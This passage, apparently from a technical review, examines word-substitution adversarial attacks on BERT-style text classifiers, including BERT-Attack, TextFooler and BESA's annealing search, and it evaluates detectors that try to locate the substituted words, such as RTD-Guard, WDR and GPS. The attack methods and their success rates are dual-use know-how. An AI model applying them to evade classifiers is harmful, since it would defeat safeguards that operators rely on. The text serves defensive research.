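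MNLI is not ideal for testing a ranking, because its hypotheses average only 11 words. That leaves few words to choose from, and 8.8% is about one word. Some replacements also changed the right answer, since human judges labelled 90% of the original pairs correctly but only 70% of the attacked ones. The results are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues report the 7.9% beside a similarity score, but in their main results the 7.9% belongs to attacks on the hypothesis and the score to attacks on the premise. If the test was really on premises, the first row should show an accuracy of 11.9% with 7.9% of words changed, and the ranked order would still perform much better.

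Jin and colleagues found that ranking had a much larger effect in TextFooler. They compared the ranked attack with one that changed the same share of words but picked them at random. BERT's accuracy after the random attack was 68.3% on short film reviews, 80.8% on news items and 59.2% on another collection of sentence pairs, compared with 11.5%, 12.5% and 4.0% after the ranked attack. Much of the difference from the MNLI result is probably because TextFooler's random version had to stop at a fixed share of words, whereas BERT-Attack's could change more.

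Yoo and colleagues, who compared search methods using the same available substitutes, set no such limit. They attacked BERT on two review datasets with three sources of synonyms. In five of the six combinations, ranking words with the unknown-word token raised the share of successful attacks by less than five percentage points over random order. In the sixth, on Yelp reviews, it raised the share from 72.3% to 92.3%.

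These tests suggest that the ranking mainly reduces the number of words an attacker has to change. It has less effect on whether the attack succeeds if the attacker may change as many words as necessary.

An attacker also doesn't need to score every word. *TextBugger* finds the important sentences first, then scores only the words in them by deletion. *FASTWORDBUG* (Goodman, Lv and Wang, 2020) also ranks the sentences, but then picks words whose part of speech has tended to produce the largest drop in other texts. It compares its ranking with those of TextBugger and DeepWordBug, using the same misspellings for all three and altering 10% of the words in long film reviews. A convolutional classifier's accuracy fell to 13.0% with FASTWORDBUG's ranking, 16.5% with TextBugger's and 34.0% with DeepWordBug's.

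### How many words an attack changes

The argument for masking begins with the premise that the attacker changed few words. Li and colleagues give the average share that BERT-Attack and TextFooler changed when the victim was BERT. Multiplying each share by the average length of the texts gives a rough number of words:

| Collection | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
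| Fake news articles | 885 | 1.1% (about 10 words) | 11.7% (about 104) |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 4.4% (about 9) | 6.1% (about 13) |
| Yelp reviews | 157 | 4.1% (about 6) | 12.8% (about 20) |
| AG News items | 43 | 15.4% (about 7) | 22.0% (about 9) |
| MNLI hypotheses | 11 | 8.8% (about 1) | 15.2% (about 2) |

The premise holds well for BERT-Attack on long reviews, where it leaves more than 95% of the words unchanged. Li and colleagues suggest that classifiers judge such reviews by a handful of words, so an attacker needs to change only those. These words don't have to express an opinion. In one of their examples, the visible change to a negative film review is from "story" to "plot".

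The premise is weaker on AG News, where the task is to sort news items into four topics and BERT-Attack changes 15.4% of the words. A news item probably shows its topic in many of its words (teams, scores, place names), so changing one or two leaves plenty of evidence for the right label. The premise can be just as weak for short opinions. TextFooler changed a quarter of the words in a 12-word film review to turn it from negative to positive, replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully".

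PWWS changed even more words, replacing 35% of them when attacking a recurrent classifier on Yahoo! Answers, as Ren and colleagues report. Texts that resisted the attack may partly explain that figure, because PWWS keeps replacing words until the label changes or it has gone through the whole text.

BERT-Attack changes only a small share of the words in a review, but that is still about six words in an average Yelp review and nine in an average IMDB review. A defender who masks one of them leaves the other five or eight in place. The small share supports the idea that changed words are rare, but it does not show that testing them one at a time is enough. Of the collections in the table, only the MNLI hypotheses come close to one changed word per text, and an 11-word sentence has few unimportant words for the changed word to stand out against.

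The share of words an attack changes also depends on the software and settings. In *BESA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues ran BERT-Attack in the TextAttack framework against BERT on IMDB, and it changed 7.8% of the words, compared with the 4.4% that Li and colleagues report.

### Combinations that a fixed order misses

BESA, an attack published in 2021, responds to a problem with fixed word rankings. Yang and colleagues found that replacing the three top-ranked words together could fail to change the label when replacing only the first and third succeeded. An attack that works strictly down the list would not try the first and third without the second, so it may replace a fourth and fifth word and change more of the text than necessary.

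BESA therefore treats the choice of words as a search over combinations. It finds the best substitute for each word and sorts the words by how much that substitute lowers the true label's probability. It then changes words picked at random, starting at the top of the list and reaching further down as it goes. After each change it computes

y = P(true label) + 0.01 × (number of words changed)

and keeps the change if y falls. If y rises, it may keep the change anyway, with probability exp(−(rise in y) / temperature), where the temperature is a setting that goes down during the search. This technique, simulated annealing, lets a search get past a choice that looked good at first but leads nowhere.

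At the published settings, however, the formula rejects almost no changes. The temperature starts at 1,000 and the search ends when the temperature drops to 50, while a single change can raise y by at most 1.01, so the chance of keeping a harmful change is always at least 98%. The search mostly tries many random combinations of high-ranking words and stops at the first that works.

Against BERT on IMDB, BESA succeeded on 99.8% of the texts and changed 2.7% of the words. BAE, which also takes its candidates from a masked language model, succeeded on 89.9% and changed 4.8%. Part of the gain may come from looser rules, since BESA accepts a similarity score of 0.5 and BAE requires 0.8. Yoo and colleagues had warned about comparisons like this, which change both the search method and the set of permitted substitutes.

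Yoo and colleagues' own benchmark avoids the problem and supports the objection to fixed rankings. It included beam search, which tries replacing every word in the text, keeps the few best versions, and repeats the process on each. It also included particle swarm optimisation, which *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2020) had brought to word substitution. This method keeps a population of altered texts that borrow replacements from the best versions found so far. On Yelp reviews with WordNet synonyms, an attack that ranked words with the unknown-word token succeeded 55.3% of the time, beam search 67.3% and particle swarm optimisation 74.9%. Beam search and particle swarm optimisation ran the classifier many more times, so Yoo and colleagues still recommend ranking for long texts or when time is short.

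A defender therefore can't assume that the changed words had the highest leave-one-out scores in the original text. An attack that searches over combinations can change words that had low scores individually, and so can one that ranks words but has to go far down its list.

Ranking attacks are still used alongside newer search methods. TextAttack's documentation still lists BERT-Attack among its ready-made attacks. The 2024 attacks on Indian-language classifiers score words as TextFooler does, and BeamAttack, from 2025, scores them as BERT-Attack does.

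## Whether the defender's ranking finds the changed words

Attackers and defenders compute leave-one-out scores in the same way, but from different inputs. The attacker ranks words using the original text and its true label, and *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) proposes disrupting this ranking by adding noise inside the classifier. The defender has only the altered text and the wrong label the classifier now gives it. Attackers' success with these scores therefore does not show that a defender can use them to find the changed words.

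### One replacement, two scores

Suppose the attacker replaced only word i. Let x be the original text, x′ the altered text, t the true label and w the wrong one. The two texts differ at a single position, so masking that position gives the same string in both cases. For example, "the worst trash" and "the tough trash" both become "the [MASK] trash". In symbols, x′₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ, so the defender's score for the changed word is

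s′(i) = p(w | x′) − p(w | x₋ᵢ)

The last term is the classifier's confidence in the wrong label on the original text with one word missing. The drop is large only if the classifier still assigns that incomplete text to the true class.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives the wrong class a confidence of 0.60 on the altered text, and the defender masks a word that the attacker changed. If confidence in the true class then rises from 0.40 to 0.70, confidence in the wrong class drops by 0.30, and the predicted label becomes correct. If confidence in the true class rises only to 0.45, confidence in the wrong class drops by just 0.05, and the predicted label stays wrong even though the defender masked the right word.

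The attacker's score for the same word behaves the other way round. If the classifier gave the true class 0.95 on the original text, the scores are:

| True class's probability on the masked text | Attacker's score | Defender's score | Label after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | True |
| 0.45 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 | 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 | Wrong |

In both rows the two scores add up to 0.55, the total fall in the true class's probability from 0.95 to 0.40. With two classes, the scores add up to the total fall for any single replacement, because the attacker's score measures the change from the original word to the gap and the defender's score measures the change from the gap to the substitute. For an attack with a given total effect, the more the original word mattered, the smaller the drop the defender sees.

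The two stages of an attack such as BERT-Attack therefore have opposite effects on the defender's score. The attack first favours words whose removal does a lot of damage, which lowers the score. It then tries many substitutes and keeps the most harmful one, which raises the score because that substitute does more damage than removing the word would.

Misspellings can make the drop disappear. If a word-based classifier already treats "Artsit" as "unknown", a defender who replaces it with the "unknown" token gives the classifier the same input as before, and the changed word scores zero. This does not apply exactly to BERT, which splits a misspelling into pieces. But if an attacker only added a word, deleting it restores the original text, so the defender's score measures the full effect of the attack.

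The changed word ranks first only if masking it lowers the model's confidence in the wrong class more than masking any other word does. In the attacked film review, masking the unchanged word "absolutely" lowered that confidence by 0.29. A changed word with a drop of 0.30 would barely outrank it, and one with a drop of 0.05 could easily rank below several unchanged words.

If the attacker replaced several words, the same reasoning applies to each, except that masking one leaves the others in the text, and they may keep the label wrong.

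### When the wrong label itself matters

With two classes, using the wrong label instead of the true one doesn't change the defender's ranking, because any probability the wrong class loses when a word is masked goes to the true class. The defender's disadvantage is not having the original text.

With three or more classes, masking a word can move probability from one wrong label to another. Suppose a news classifier mislabels an altered sports item, giving "Sci/Tech" 0.60, "Sports" 0.30, and "Business" and "World" 0.05 each. Masking the changed word lowers "Sci/Tech" to 0.20 and raises "Sports" to 0.70. Masking an untouched word lowers "Sci/Tech" to 0.15, but raises "Business" to 0.45 and "Sports" only to 0.35. Ranking the words by the fall in the wrong label therefore puts the untouched word first, at 0.45 against 0.40. Ranking them by the rise in the true label would put the changed word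 first, at 0.40 against 0.05, but the defender can't compute that ranking without knowing that the item was about sport.

Comparing results across datasets can show how much the label matters in practice. If it were the main obstacle, methods that rely on the predicted label should do noticeably worse on news items sorted into four topics than on reviews labelled positive or negative.

### The case for looking at odd words instead

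Zhu and colleagues built RTD-Guard on the view that ranking words by importance is the wrong way to find the changed ones. The first of their two arguments is that what they call label shift severely degrades detection. The attacker chose words using the true label, but the defender ranks them using the label produced by the attack.

Their other argument, which they call signal entanglement, is that a defender may raise a false alarm on clean text, because masking the adjectives that express the opinion in an unaltered review also lowers the model's confidence.

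The argument about clean text is stronger than the one about label shift. Label shift cannot change the ranking when there are two classes, as shown above, and two of the three collections Zhu and colleagues tested have two classes. When they discuss entanglement, they also accept that the words with high gradient importance in an adversarial text correspond to the attacker's changes. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that the changed label ruins the ranking.

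RTD-Guard looks for words that seem out of place, regardless of their effect on the classifier. It uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, a language model trained with two networks. The generator fills randomly masked positions (typically 15% of the text) with plausible words, and the discriminator is trained to classify every token as original or replaced. This task, called replaced token detection, closely resembles the defender's, since attacks such as BERT-Attack and BAE also take their substitutes from a masked language model. The main difference is that an attacker picks positions and words to mislead a classifier, whereas the generator fills random positions.

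The method has four steps:

1. Run the discriminator on the text to get each token's probability of being a replacement.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities, all at once.
3. Run the victim classifier on the full text and on the masked text.
4. Square the change in confidence in the originally predicted class. If the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3, treat the text as adversarial.

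The victim classifier does not help choose the words, so the wrong label cannot affect the choice, but step 4 still uses that label. To detect an attack, RTD-Guard measures the same kind of confidence change as a leave-one-out score, but it masks several tokens together, and the squaring makes a rise count as well as a fall.

### Masking more words

To test their argument about clean text, Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with GradMask (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022). GradMask uses gradients to find suspicious tokens and then masks them, so it needs access to the model's internals. When Zhu and colleagues masked more tokens with both methods, GradMask became less accurate overall, mainly because it wrongly flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard stayed about as accurate or improved.

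They attribute the difference to what each method masks in a clean text. GradMask masks words in order of importance, so each additional mask removes more of the meaning. The discriminator tends to rank proper nouns, rare names and connecting words first, and masking these seldom changes the label.

The result fits this explanation, but it concerns masking several words together. A leave-one-out ranking masks one word at a time and puts it back, so it never removes all the opinion words from a review. It still gives high scores to natural key words, so a defender who flags every high-scoring word will flag some of those.

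The discriminator is weak against substitutes that fit their sentence perfectly, because its signal depends on the substitute being slightly odd in context. BERT-Attack's change from "story" to "plot" in a film review is a likely example. Zhu and colleagues also give as a limitation that the discriminator must have been trained on the language of the text.

They show three attacked news items together with the tokens that RTD-Guard masked, which makes it possible to count how many changed words it found:

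| Topic of the item | Changed words | Changed words masked at least in part | Masks on unchanged text | Confidence after the attack | Confidence after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail fraud | 3 | 3 | 1 | World, 0.54 | Sci/Tech, 0.96 |
| Adoption of an orphan | 2 | 2 | 2 | Sci/Tech, 0.72 | World, 0.99 |
| Olympic cycling | 11 | 5 | 0 | Sci/Tech, 0.63 | Sports, 0.98 |

Masking restored the true label each time. In the fraud item, the attacker had changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the discriminator picked out all three words, along with an untouched "chief" in the headline. In the adoption item, two of the five masks covered the remains of a badly encoded apostrophe. A defender can evidently recover the label without finding most of the changes. In the cycling item, RTD-Guard left more than half of the changed words in place, including "decorating" for "medal"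 and "bicycles" for "cycling", but the classifier still returned to "Sports" with a confidence of 0.98.

These are three chosen examples. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the discriminator picks the right words across the whole test set.

### Strong detection by a leave-one-out method

Zhu and colleagues do report full results for detection. They tested all 12 combinations of three datasets (AG News, IMDB and Yelp) and four attacks on BERT (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on grammar and fluency). Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 50% for random guessing.

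RTD-Guard's AUC ranged from 96.5% to 98.9% and was the highest of all the methods in 11 of the 12 combinations. Even with the smallest of the three discriminators tested, which has 14 million parameters instead of 335 million, its AUC was at least 95.1%.

WDR, the leave-one-out method of Mosca and colleagues, was close behind. Its AUC ranged from 95.3% to 97.5%, on average 1.6 percentage points below RTD-Guard's, and it came out ahead on IMDB reviews attacked with TF-adj. The averages for each collection also show no sign of damage from label shift:

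| Collection | Classes | WDR, average AUC over four attacks | GradMask, average AUC over four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 96.6% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 2 | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Yelp | 2 | 97.0% | 97.7% |

WDR does slightly better on the four-class news items than on IMDB reviews. GradMask does worst on the news items, as expected from the label-shift argument, but its score there is only 0.6 points below its IMDB score. The collections also differ in length and subject, so gaps this small are weak evidence about the effect of the number of classes.

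The comparison favours WDR in one respect, because WDR learns from examples of adversarial texts and RTD-Guard needs none. This training may teach WDR to distinguish the pattern of scores in an attacked text from the pattern in a clean one, which a defender reading the raw scores would have to do by eye.

*Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) reports much weaker results for WDR. Across the paper's attacks and datasets, WDR's accuracy averaged 69% on texts aimed at BERT and 67% on texts aimed at RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. These results need not conflict with WDR's high AUC, because accuracy depends on the detector's threshold for calling a text adversarial and AUC does not. They do suggest that the high AUC may not lead to equally good decisions on new data.

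A high AUC also does not show that WDR's lowest values belong to the changed words, because the detector receives the values sorted by size, without the words or their positions. Mosca and colleagues found that the first three values in the sorted list influenced the detector's decisions most. They see this as consistent with replaced words moving the logits most, since an attacker usually needs to replace only two or three words, but they say they cannot be certain which patterns the detector has learned. If every word in a text had become more sensitive, the list would also start with unusually low values, even if some of them came from words the attacker had not changed.

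### Instability throughout the text

Tuck and Verma's detector, GPS, provides evidence that a defender's ranking does find the changed words, although GPS does not rank words by leave-one-out scores. Tuck and Verma compare choosing words by gradients, by attention, by Grad-SAM (which combines the two), and at random.

GPS masks the 20 top-ranked words one at a time and measures how far each masking moves the model's internal representation of the text. This representation is the average of the vectors in the model's last layer, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the averages before and after masking. A small recurrent network then takes the words' importance scores and distances, in the order the words appear in the text, and classifies the text as adversarial or not.

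Tuck and Verma tested this on AG News, IMDB and Yelp with three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug) and two victim models (RoBERTa and DeBERTa). The average distances were:

| How GPS chose the words | Clean texts | Adversarial texts | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 |
| Attention | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 |

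Adversarial texts are nearly twice as unstable as clean ones, and the ratio hardly depends on which words GPS masks. It is 1.88 when GPS masks random words and 1.93 when it uses gradients to choose them.

Most randomly chosen words are ones the attacker didn't change. At the rates Li and colleagues found for Yelp reviews, 20 random words would include about one changed by BERT-Attack, or two or three changed by TextFooler. Choosing words by gradient finds many more of the changed words, so if those words alone caused the instability, gradients should produce a far higher ratio than random choice. The ratios are similar, which suggests that an attack makes the whole text more sensitive, as it did in the film review. This sensitivity helps a defender detect an attack but not locate the changed words.

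Tuck and Verma nevertheless conclude that changed words are disproportionately sensitive compared with naturally important words. In their example, an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible" in "The film was severely awful". Masking "terrible" moves the representation by 0.028, while masking "severely" moves it by 0.012 and masking "film" by 0.010. In the original sentence, masking "awful" moves the representation by only 0.014. The example fits their conclusion, but the averages do not establish it because they combine changed and unchanged words. A proper test would compare the two groups within the same adversarial texts.

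Choosing the right words still improves GPS's decisions. Averaged over the 18 combinations of collection, attack and model, its accuracy is 88.5% with gradients and 77.5% with random words, compared with 50% for guessing. So general instability alone is a usable signal, and roughly locating the changed words adds 11 points.

### How high the changed words rank in GPS

Tuck and Verma also checked where the changed words appear in each ranking, using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In its usual form, a changed word at rank r scores 1 / log₂(r + 1) points, which is 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. NDCG is the sum of these points divided by the total for a perfect ranking, in which all the changed words come first, so the maximum is 1.

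For example, if a text has two changed words at ranks 1 and 4, the total is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.88. If the two words are at ranks 3 and 8, the NDCG is 0.50, although a defender who checks the top ten words will find both either way.

Gradients gave the best rankings for the word-level attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. When TextFooler attacked RoBERTa on AG News, the gradient rankings had an NDCG above 0.7 over the top 20 words. Attention did worse on these attacks but sometimes came close to gradients on DeepWordBug's misspellings.

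These gradients measure how sensitive the predicted class's score is to each word, and in an adversarial text the predicted class is wrong. The good result on four-class news items is therefore further evidence that a wrong label does not ruin a ranking. However, chance may explain part of that result, because news items are short and attackers change a larger share of their words, so a changed word is easier to find by chance. Scores were lower on the long IMDB reviews.

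Recall, the share of changed words that a method finds, is a more practical measure. On Yelp reviews with one to six changed words, the 20 words ranked highest by gradient included more than 80% of the changed words for all three attacks. In an average Yelp review of 157 words, 20 words picked at random would include about 13% of the changed words. However, a moderator who checked the 20 words ranked highest by gradient would find at most six changed words, so at least 70% of the words checked would be unchanged.

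Recall fell in texts with more changes. With attention, it dropped below 40% for the most heavily altered reviews, but it fell less with gradients. Some decline is unavoidable because a list of 20 words can include at most half of 40 changed words.

Tuck and Verma then tested whether better localisation goes together with better detection. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the cases in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated:

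| Texts compared | Correlation between NDCG and detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| AG News | 0.903 |
| Yelp | 0.723 |
| IMDB | 0.255 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.655 |
| TextFooler | 0.517 |
| DeepWordBug | −0.103 |

The correlations for IMDB and DeepWordBug are not statistically significant. On IMDB, GPS detected DeepWordBug's attacks on RoBERTa with 93.6% accuracy using random words and 95.8% using gradients, so finding the misspelled words made little difference. A defender who saw only the detection accuracy might wrongly assume that the method had found the misspellings.

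The strong correlations support choosing words by gradient rather than at random more than they show that each improvement in localisation leads to better detection. Each collection contributes 24 results, from four ways of choosing words, three attacks and two models. Gradients tend to do well on both measures and random choice badly on both, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

A smaller experiment shows more clearly that detection can improve without the changed words ranking any higher. Tuck and Verma tried integrated gradients, which average the gradients over several steps between a neutral input and the actual text. On AG News items attacked with TextFooler, going from 10 steps to 100 raised detection accuracy from 79.8% to 82.3%, while NDCG, the ranking score, stayed at about 0.64.

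How far all this applies to leave-one-out rankings is uncertain. Gradients only approximate them, and GPS includes no leave-one-out ranking for comparison.

### Checking the flagged words one by one

Few studies compare the words that a leave-one-out score flags with the words that the attacker changed. Many papers on defences report only detection results, and others report only whether a repair restored the label.

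TextShield is an example of the latter. Shen and colleagues flag words with high gradient importance and replace them with common synonyms, but they report no precision or recall for the flagged words. They expect changed words to have high importance because an attack that follows the gradient makes larger changes to words that matter more to the original prediction. But the repair uses importance in the altered text for the new prediction. A word can rank high in the original text while its substitute ranks low in the altered one, as the derivation above shows for leave-one-out scores.

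They provide some indirect evidence. Accuracy on adversarial texts was 7 to 11 percentage points lower when they replaced rare words instead of words chosen by importance, and 6 to 7 points lower when they replaced all nouns and verbs. Choosing by importance therefore seems to select more useful words to replace. But replacing an untouched word can also restore the label, so these results do not show how many of the attacker's changes the ranking found.

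Sabir and colleagues tested this directly. One part of their system applies BERT-Attack's ranking method to the altered text and the predicted label, and flags a word if masking it lowers the confidence by more than 0.3. They compared it with two other ways of flagging words, one based on attention and gradients and the other on how rare a word is in the training data. They ran the tests with BERT and RoBERTa on four collections, using only texts that their detector had already judged adversarial.

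They report recall and F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged words that the attacker really changed) and is high only if both are high:

| Method | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score | 60.3% | 57.8% |
| Attention and gradients | 65.6% | 60.2% |
| Word rarity | 58.3% | 59.0% |

At face value, the leave-one-out score finds about six in ten changed words, and a little under half of the words it flags are false alarms. It has the lowest F1 of the three methods, though the differences are small. Flagging every word that any of the methods picks raises recall to 75.6%.

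The true recall may be lower than reported. Recall and the false negative rate, which is the share of changed words missed, should add up to 100%, but Sabir and colleagues report 75.6% and 33.3% for the combined method, which add up to 109%. This is possibly because their "recall" is the average of the share of changed words flagged and the share of unchanged words correctly left alone. Their results for detecting whole texts support this explanation, because recall there is always identical to balanced accuracy, which is an average of that kind. The combined method wrongly flagged just 12% of unchanged words, and the leave-one-out part cannot have flagged more. If the word-level recall figures are also averages, the leave-one-out score therefore found at most about a third of the changed words.

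Results also varied with the attack. The combined method did best on PWWS, with a median F1 of 69%. It missed more than half of the changed words for TF-adj and for an attack that Sabir and colleagues label BAE but describe as BERT-Attack. They do not break down the leave-one-out results by attack, so their results don't show whether that score works better on some attacks than on others.

A method trained specifically to find changed words also struggles when the changes are subtle. Zhou and colleagues trained a BERT model to label every token as changed or unchanged, without using the victim classifier's confidence at all. They tested it on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences averaging 19 words, and on IMDB reviews averaging 262 words. Its F1 scores were:

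| Type of change | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted character | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Random replacement word | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Word with a similar vector | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| All types of change | 0.80 | 0.51 |

Words with similar vectors tend to appear in similar contexts, but aren't always good synonyms. In one of their examples, "Old-form moviemaking at its best" becomes "Old-form moviemaking at its way". Of the changes they tested, replacing a word with one that has a similar vector is the closest to a synonym attack. On IMDB reviews, the trained model found only about a fifth of these replacements, and about four out of five words it flagged were unchanged.

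## What to put in the place of the removed word

A defender who removes a word has to choose what the classifier receives in its place. The argument for masking assumes that this takes away the word's influence and does nothing else. Defenders have four common choices, shown here for the changed word "tough" in the attacked film review:

| Choice | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | absolutely the trash I have ever seen |
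| Unknown-word token | absolutely the [unknown] trash I have ever seen |
| Mask token | absolutely the [MASK] trash I have ever seen |
| Word from a masked language model | absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen |

None of the four fully meets the assumption. Deletion adds nothing, but it moves every later word forward one position and can break the grammar, as it does here. The unknown-word token keeps the other words in position, but it seldom appears in a BERT classifier's input because BERT splits rare words into pieces. The mask token appears in BERT's first stage of training but not in fine-tuning. A predicted word gives the classifier ordinary text, but it can itself affect the prediction. "Worst" would push the classifier towards negative, while "best", which fits the gap equally well, would push it towards positive.

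### When the gap itself lowers confidence

A text with a gap in it is out of distribution, meaning it differs from the texts used to fine-tune the classifier. The classifier's confidence on such a text may be unreliable, so part of the drop in confidence may come from the strange input itself. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) traces this objection to Kim and colleagues, Harbecke and Alt (2020), and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021).

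The leave-one-out score can be split into two parts. Let p̄ᵢ be the classifier's average confidence in the predicted class when natural words fill position i. Then

s(i) = [p(y | x) − p̄ᵢ] + [p̄ᵢ − p(y | x₋ᵢ)]

The first bracket is the effect of having this word instead of a typical one, and the second is the effect of leaving a gap instead of a typical word. If the gap had the same effect everywhere, it would raise every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. It distorts the ranking only if its effect on the classifier varies from one position to another. That seems likely, since removing a verb usually damages a sentence more than removing an adverb.

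The second bracket can also be negative, because a classifier may stay confident on a damaged text, as Feng and colleagues' model did after "Broncos" was removed.

Pham and colleagues measured how much a single gap disturbs a classifier. They fine-tuned BERT on three collections: film-review sentences (SST), pairs of sentences (e-SNLI), and reading-comprehension passages of about 300 tokens (MultiRC). They then changed the test texts and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost:

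| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced by BERT's prediction | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half of the words deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting a word lowers accuracy by at most 1.3 points more than replacing it with a plausible one. Even that difference may overstate the effect of the gap left by deletion, because BERT often predicts the original word. But accuracy changes only when the label does, so this table would not show a drop like the one for "absolutely" in the attacked film review, which left the label unchanged. The texts were also unaltered, and an attack can make a classifier more sensitive to every word.

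### Averaging over likely words

The proposed remedy is to estimate p̄ᵢ and use it in place of the confidence on the masked text. Kim and colleagues call this input marginalization, and Pham and colleagues credit Harbecke and Alt with the same idea. A masked language model reads the text with word i masked and gives each word w in its vocabulary a probability q(w | x₋ᵢ). The classifier then scores the text with each w in the gap, and the results are averaged using these probabilities as weights:

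p̄ᵢ = Σ q(w | x₋ᵢ) × p(y | x with w at position i)

The sum runs over all words w. The score is the fall from p(y | x) to p̄ᵢ, measured in base-2 log-odds:

score(i) = log₂[p(y | x) / (1 − p(y | x))] − log₂[p̄ᵢ / (1 − p̄ᵢ)]

BERT's vocabulary is far too large to try in full at every position. Kim and colleagues kept only words with a probability of at least 0.00001. Pham and colleagues kept the ten most likely words, which on average covered 81% to 92% of the probability, depending on the collection.

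Suppose an attacker changes "a total mess of a film" to "a bold mess of a film", and the classifier now calls it positive with a confidence of 0.90. The numbers below are invented, with three fillers for the changed word and three for an untouched one:

| Position | Filler | Probability of the filler | Confidence in positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| bold (changed) | total | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| | complete | 0.30 | 0.15 |
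| | beautiful | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| film (untouched) | film | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| | movie | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| | book | 0.05 | 0.80 |

For "bold", the average is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.20, a drop of 0.70. For "film", it is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.892, a drop of less than 0.01. In base-2 log-odds, the scores are 5.2 for "bold" and 0.1 for "film".

Suppose the confidence with the mask token is 0.40 at "bold" and 0.70 at "film". The plain leave-one-out scores are then 0.50 and 0.20. Almost all of the 0.20 for "film" comes from the mask token itself, and averaging removes that part. At "bold", the mask token instead makes the plain score smaller than the averaged one, because the classifier's prediction is less negative with the mask token than with "total" or "complete".

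### Whether the remedy beat plain deletion

Pham and colleagues compared the averaged score with plain deletion in six tests and found no evidence that averaging was better.

Two of the tests remove a text's highest-scoring words one at a time, until 20% are gone, and track the classifier's confidence. A lower average confidence means that the scores found more important words. One test deletes the words, and the other replaces them with BERT's top prediction. Pham and colleagues also scored words by substituting the unknown-word token or the padding token, which normally fills unused space after a short text:

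| Collection and test | Averaging | Deletion | Unknown-word token | Padding token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.446 | 0.437 |
| SST-2, words replaced | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.497 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 | 0.374 | 0.280 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced | 0.282 | 0.333 | 0.364 | 0.324 |

Deletion does best when the test deletes words and averaging when the test replaces them, so each test favours the score that removes words in the same way. Pham and colleagues reject Kim and colleagues' conclusion that averaging works better because that study used only the replacement test and did not include plain deletion.

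The other four tests avoid or reduce this bias. In two of them, Pham and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of words from every training and test example in SST-2, then trained new classifiers on what was left. The better the scores identify important words, the less accurate the new classifiers should be. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy was 74.6% using deletion scores, 76.2% using averaged scores, and 89.2% using random selection. The difference between deletion and averaging was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but it was the only significant difference in six comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

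The next test compared high-scoring words with those that human annotators had marked as important. Deletion had the higher F1 on all three collections, by a small margin on SST (0.53 against 0.52) and a larger one on the long MultiRC passages (0.23 against 0.09).

In the last test, Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer, which should greatly change any score that describes the classifier. On SST-2, 71% of the deletion scores and 62% of the averaged scores changed sign.

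They explain the result by the low scores that predictable words get. If the language model gives the original word a probability of q, then p̄ᵢ is at least q × p(y | x), so the drop in probability can't exceed (1 − q) × p(y | x). In the invented example, "film" can't score above 0.18, even if "movie" and "book" both reverse the label. BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% of tokens on SST, 59% on e-SNLI and 65% on MultiRC, and its average probability in those cases was above 0.8. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's averaged score is close to zero for any classifier, although annotators had marked it as important.

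Averaging lowers the scores of words that are predictable from their context, which is a defect in a method meant to explain a classifier but could help someone looking for an attacker's changes. The original writer's words are often predictable, while a clumsy substitute such as "tough" is not, so many untouched words would score lower. Substitutes that fit well, as many of BERT-Attack's should, would also score lower. Pham and colleagues tested only unaltered texts, so their results don't show whether averaging helps to find changed words.

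Replacing the removed words did help somewhat when many were missing. LIME, another method of explaining classifiers, repeatedly deletes about half of a text's words at random. When BERT filled those gaps, LIME scored better in the retraining tests but agreed no better with the human annotators. The choice of replacement may therefore matter more to a defender who masks several words together than to one who masks them one at a time.

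### Masking and refilling as a detector

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, use predicted words to detect attacks. Their method, MLMD, has four steps:

1. Mask one word and have a masked language model (RoBERTa by default) suggest its three most likely fillers.
2. Run the victim classifier on each of the three refilled texts.
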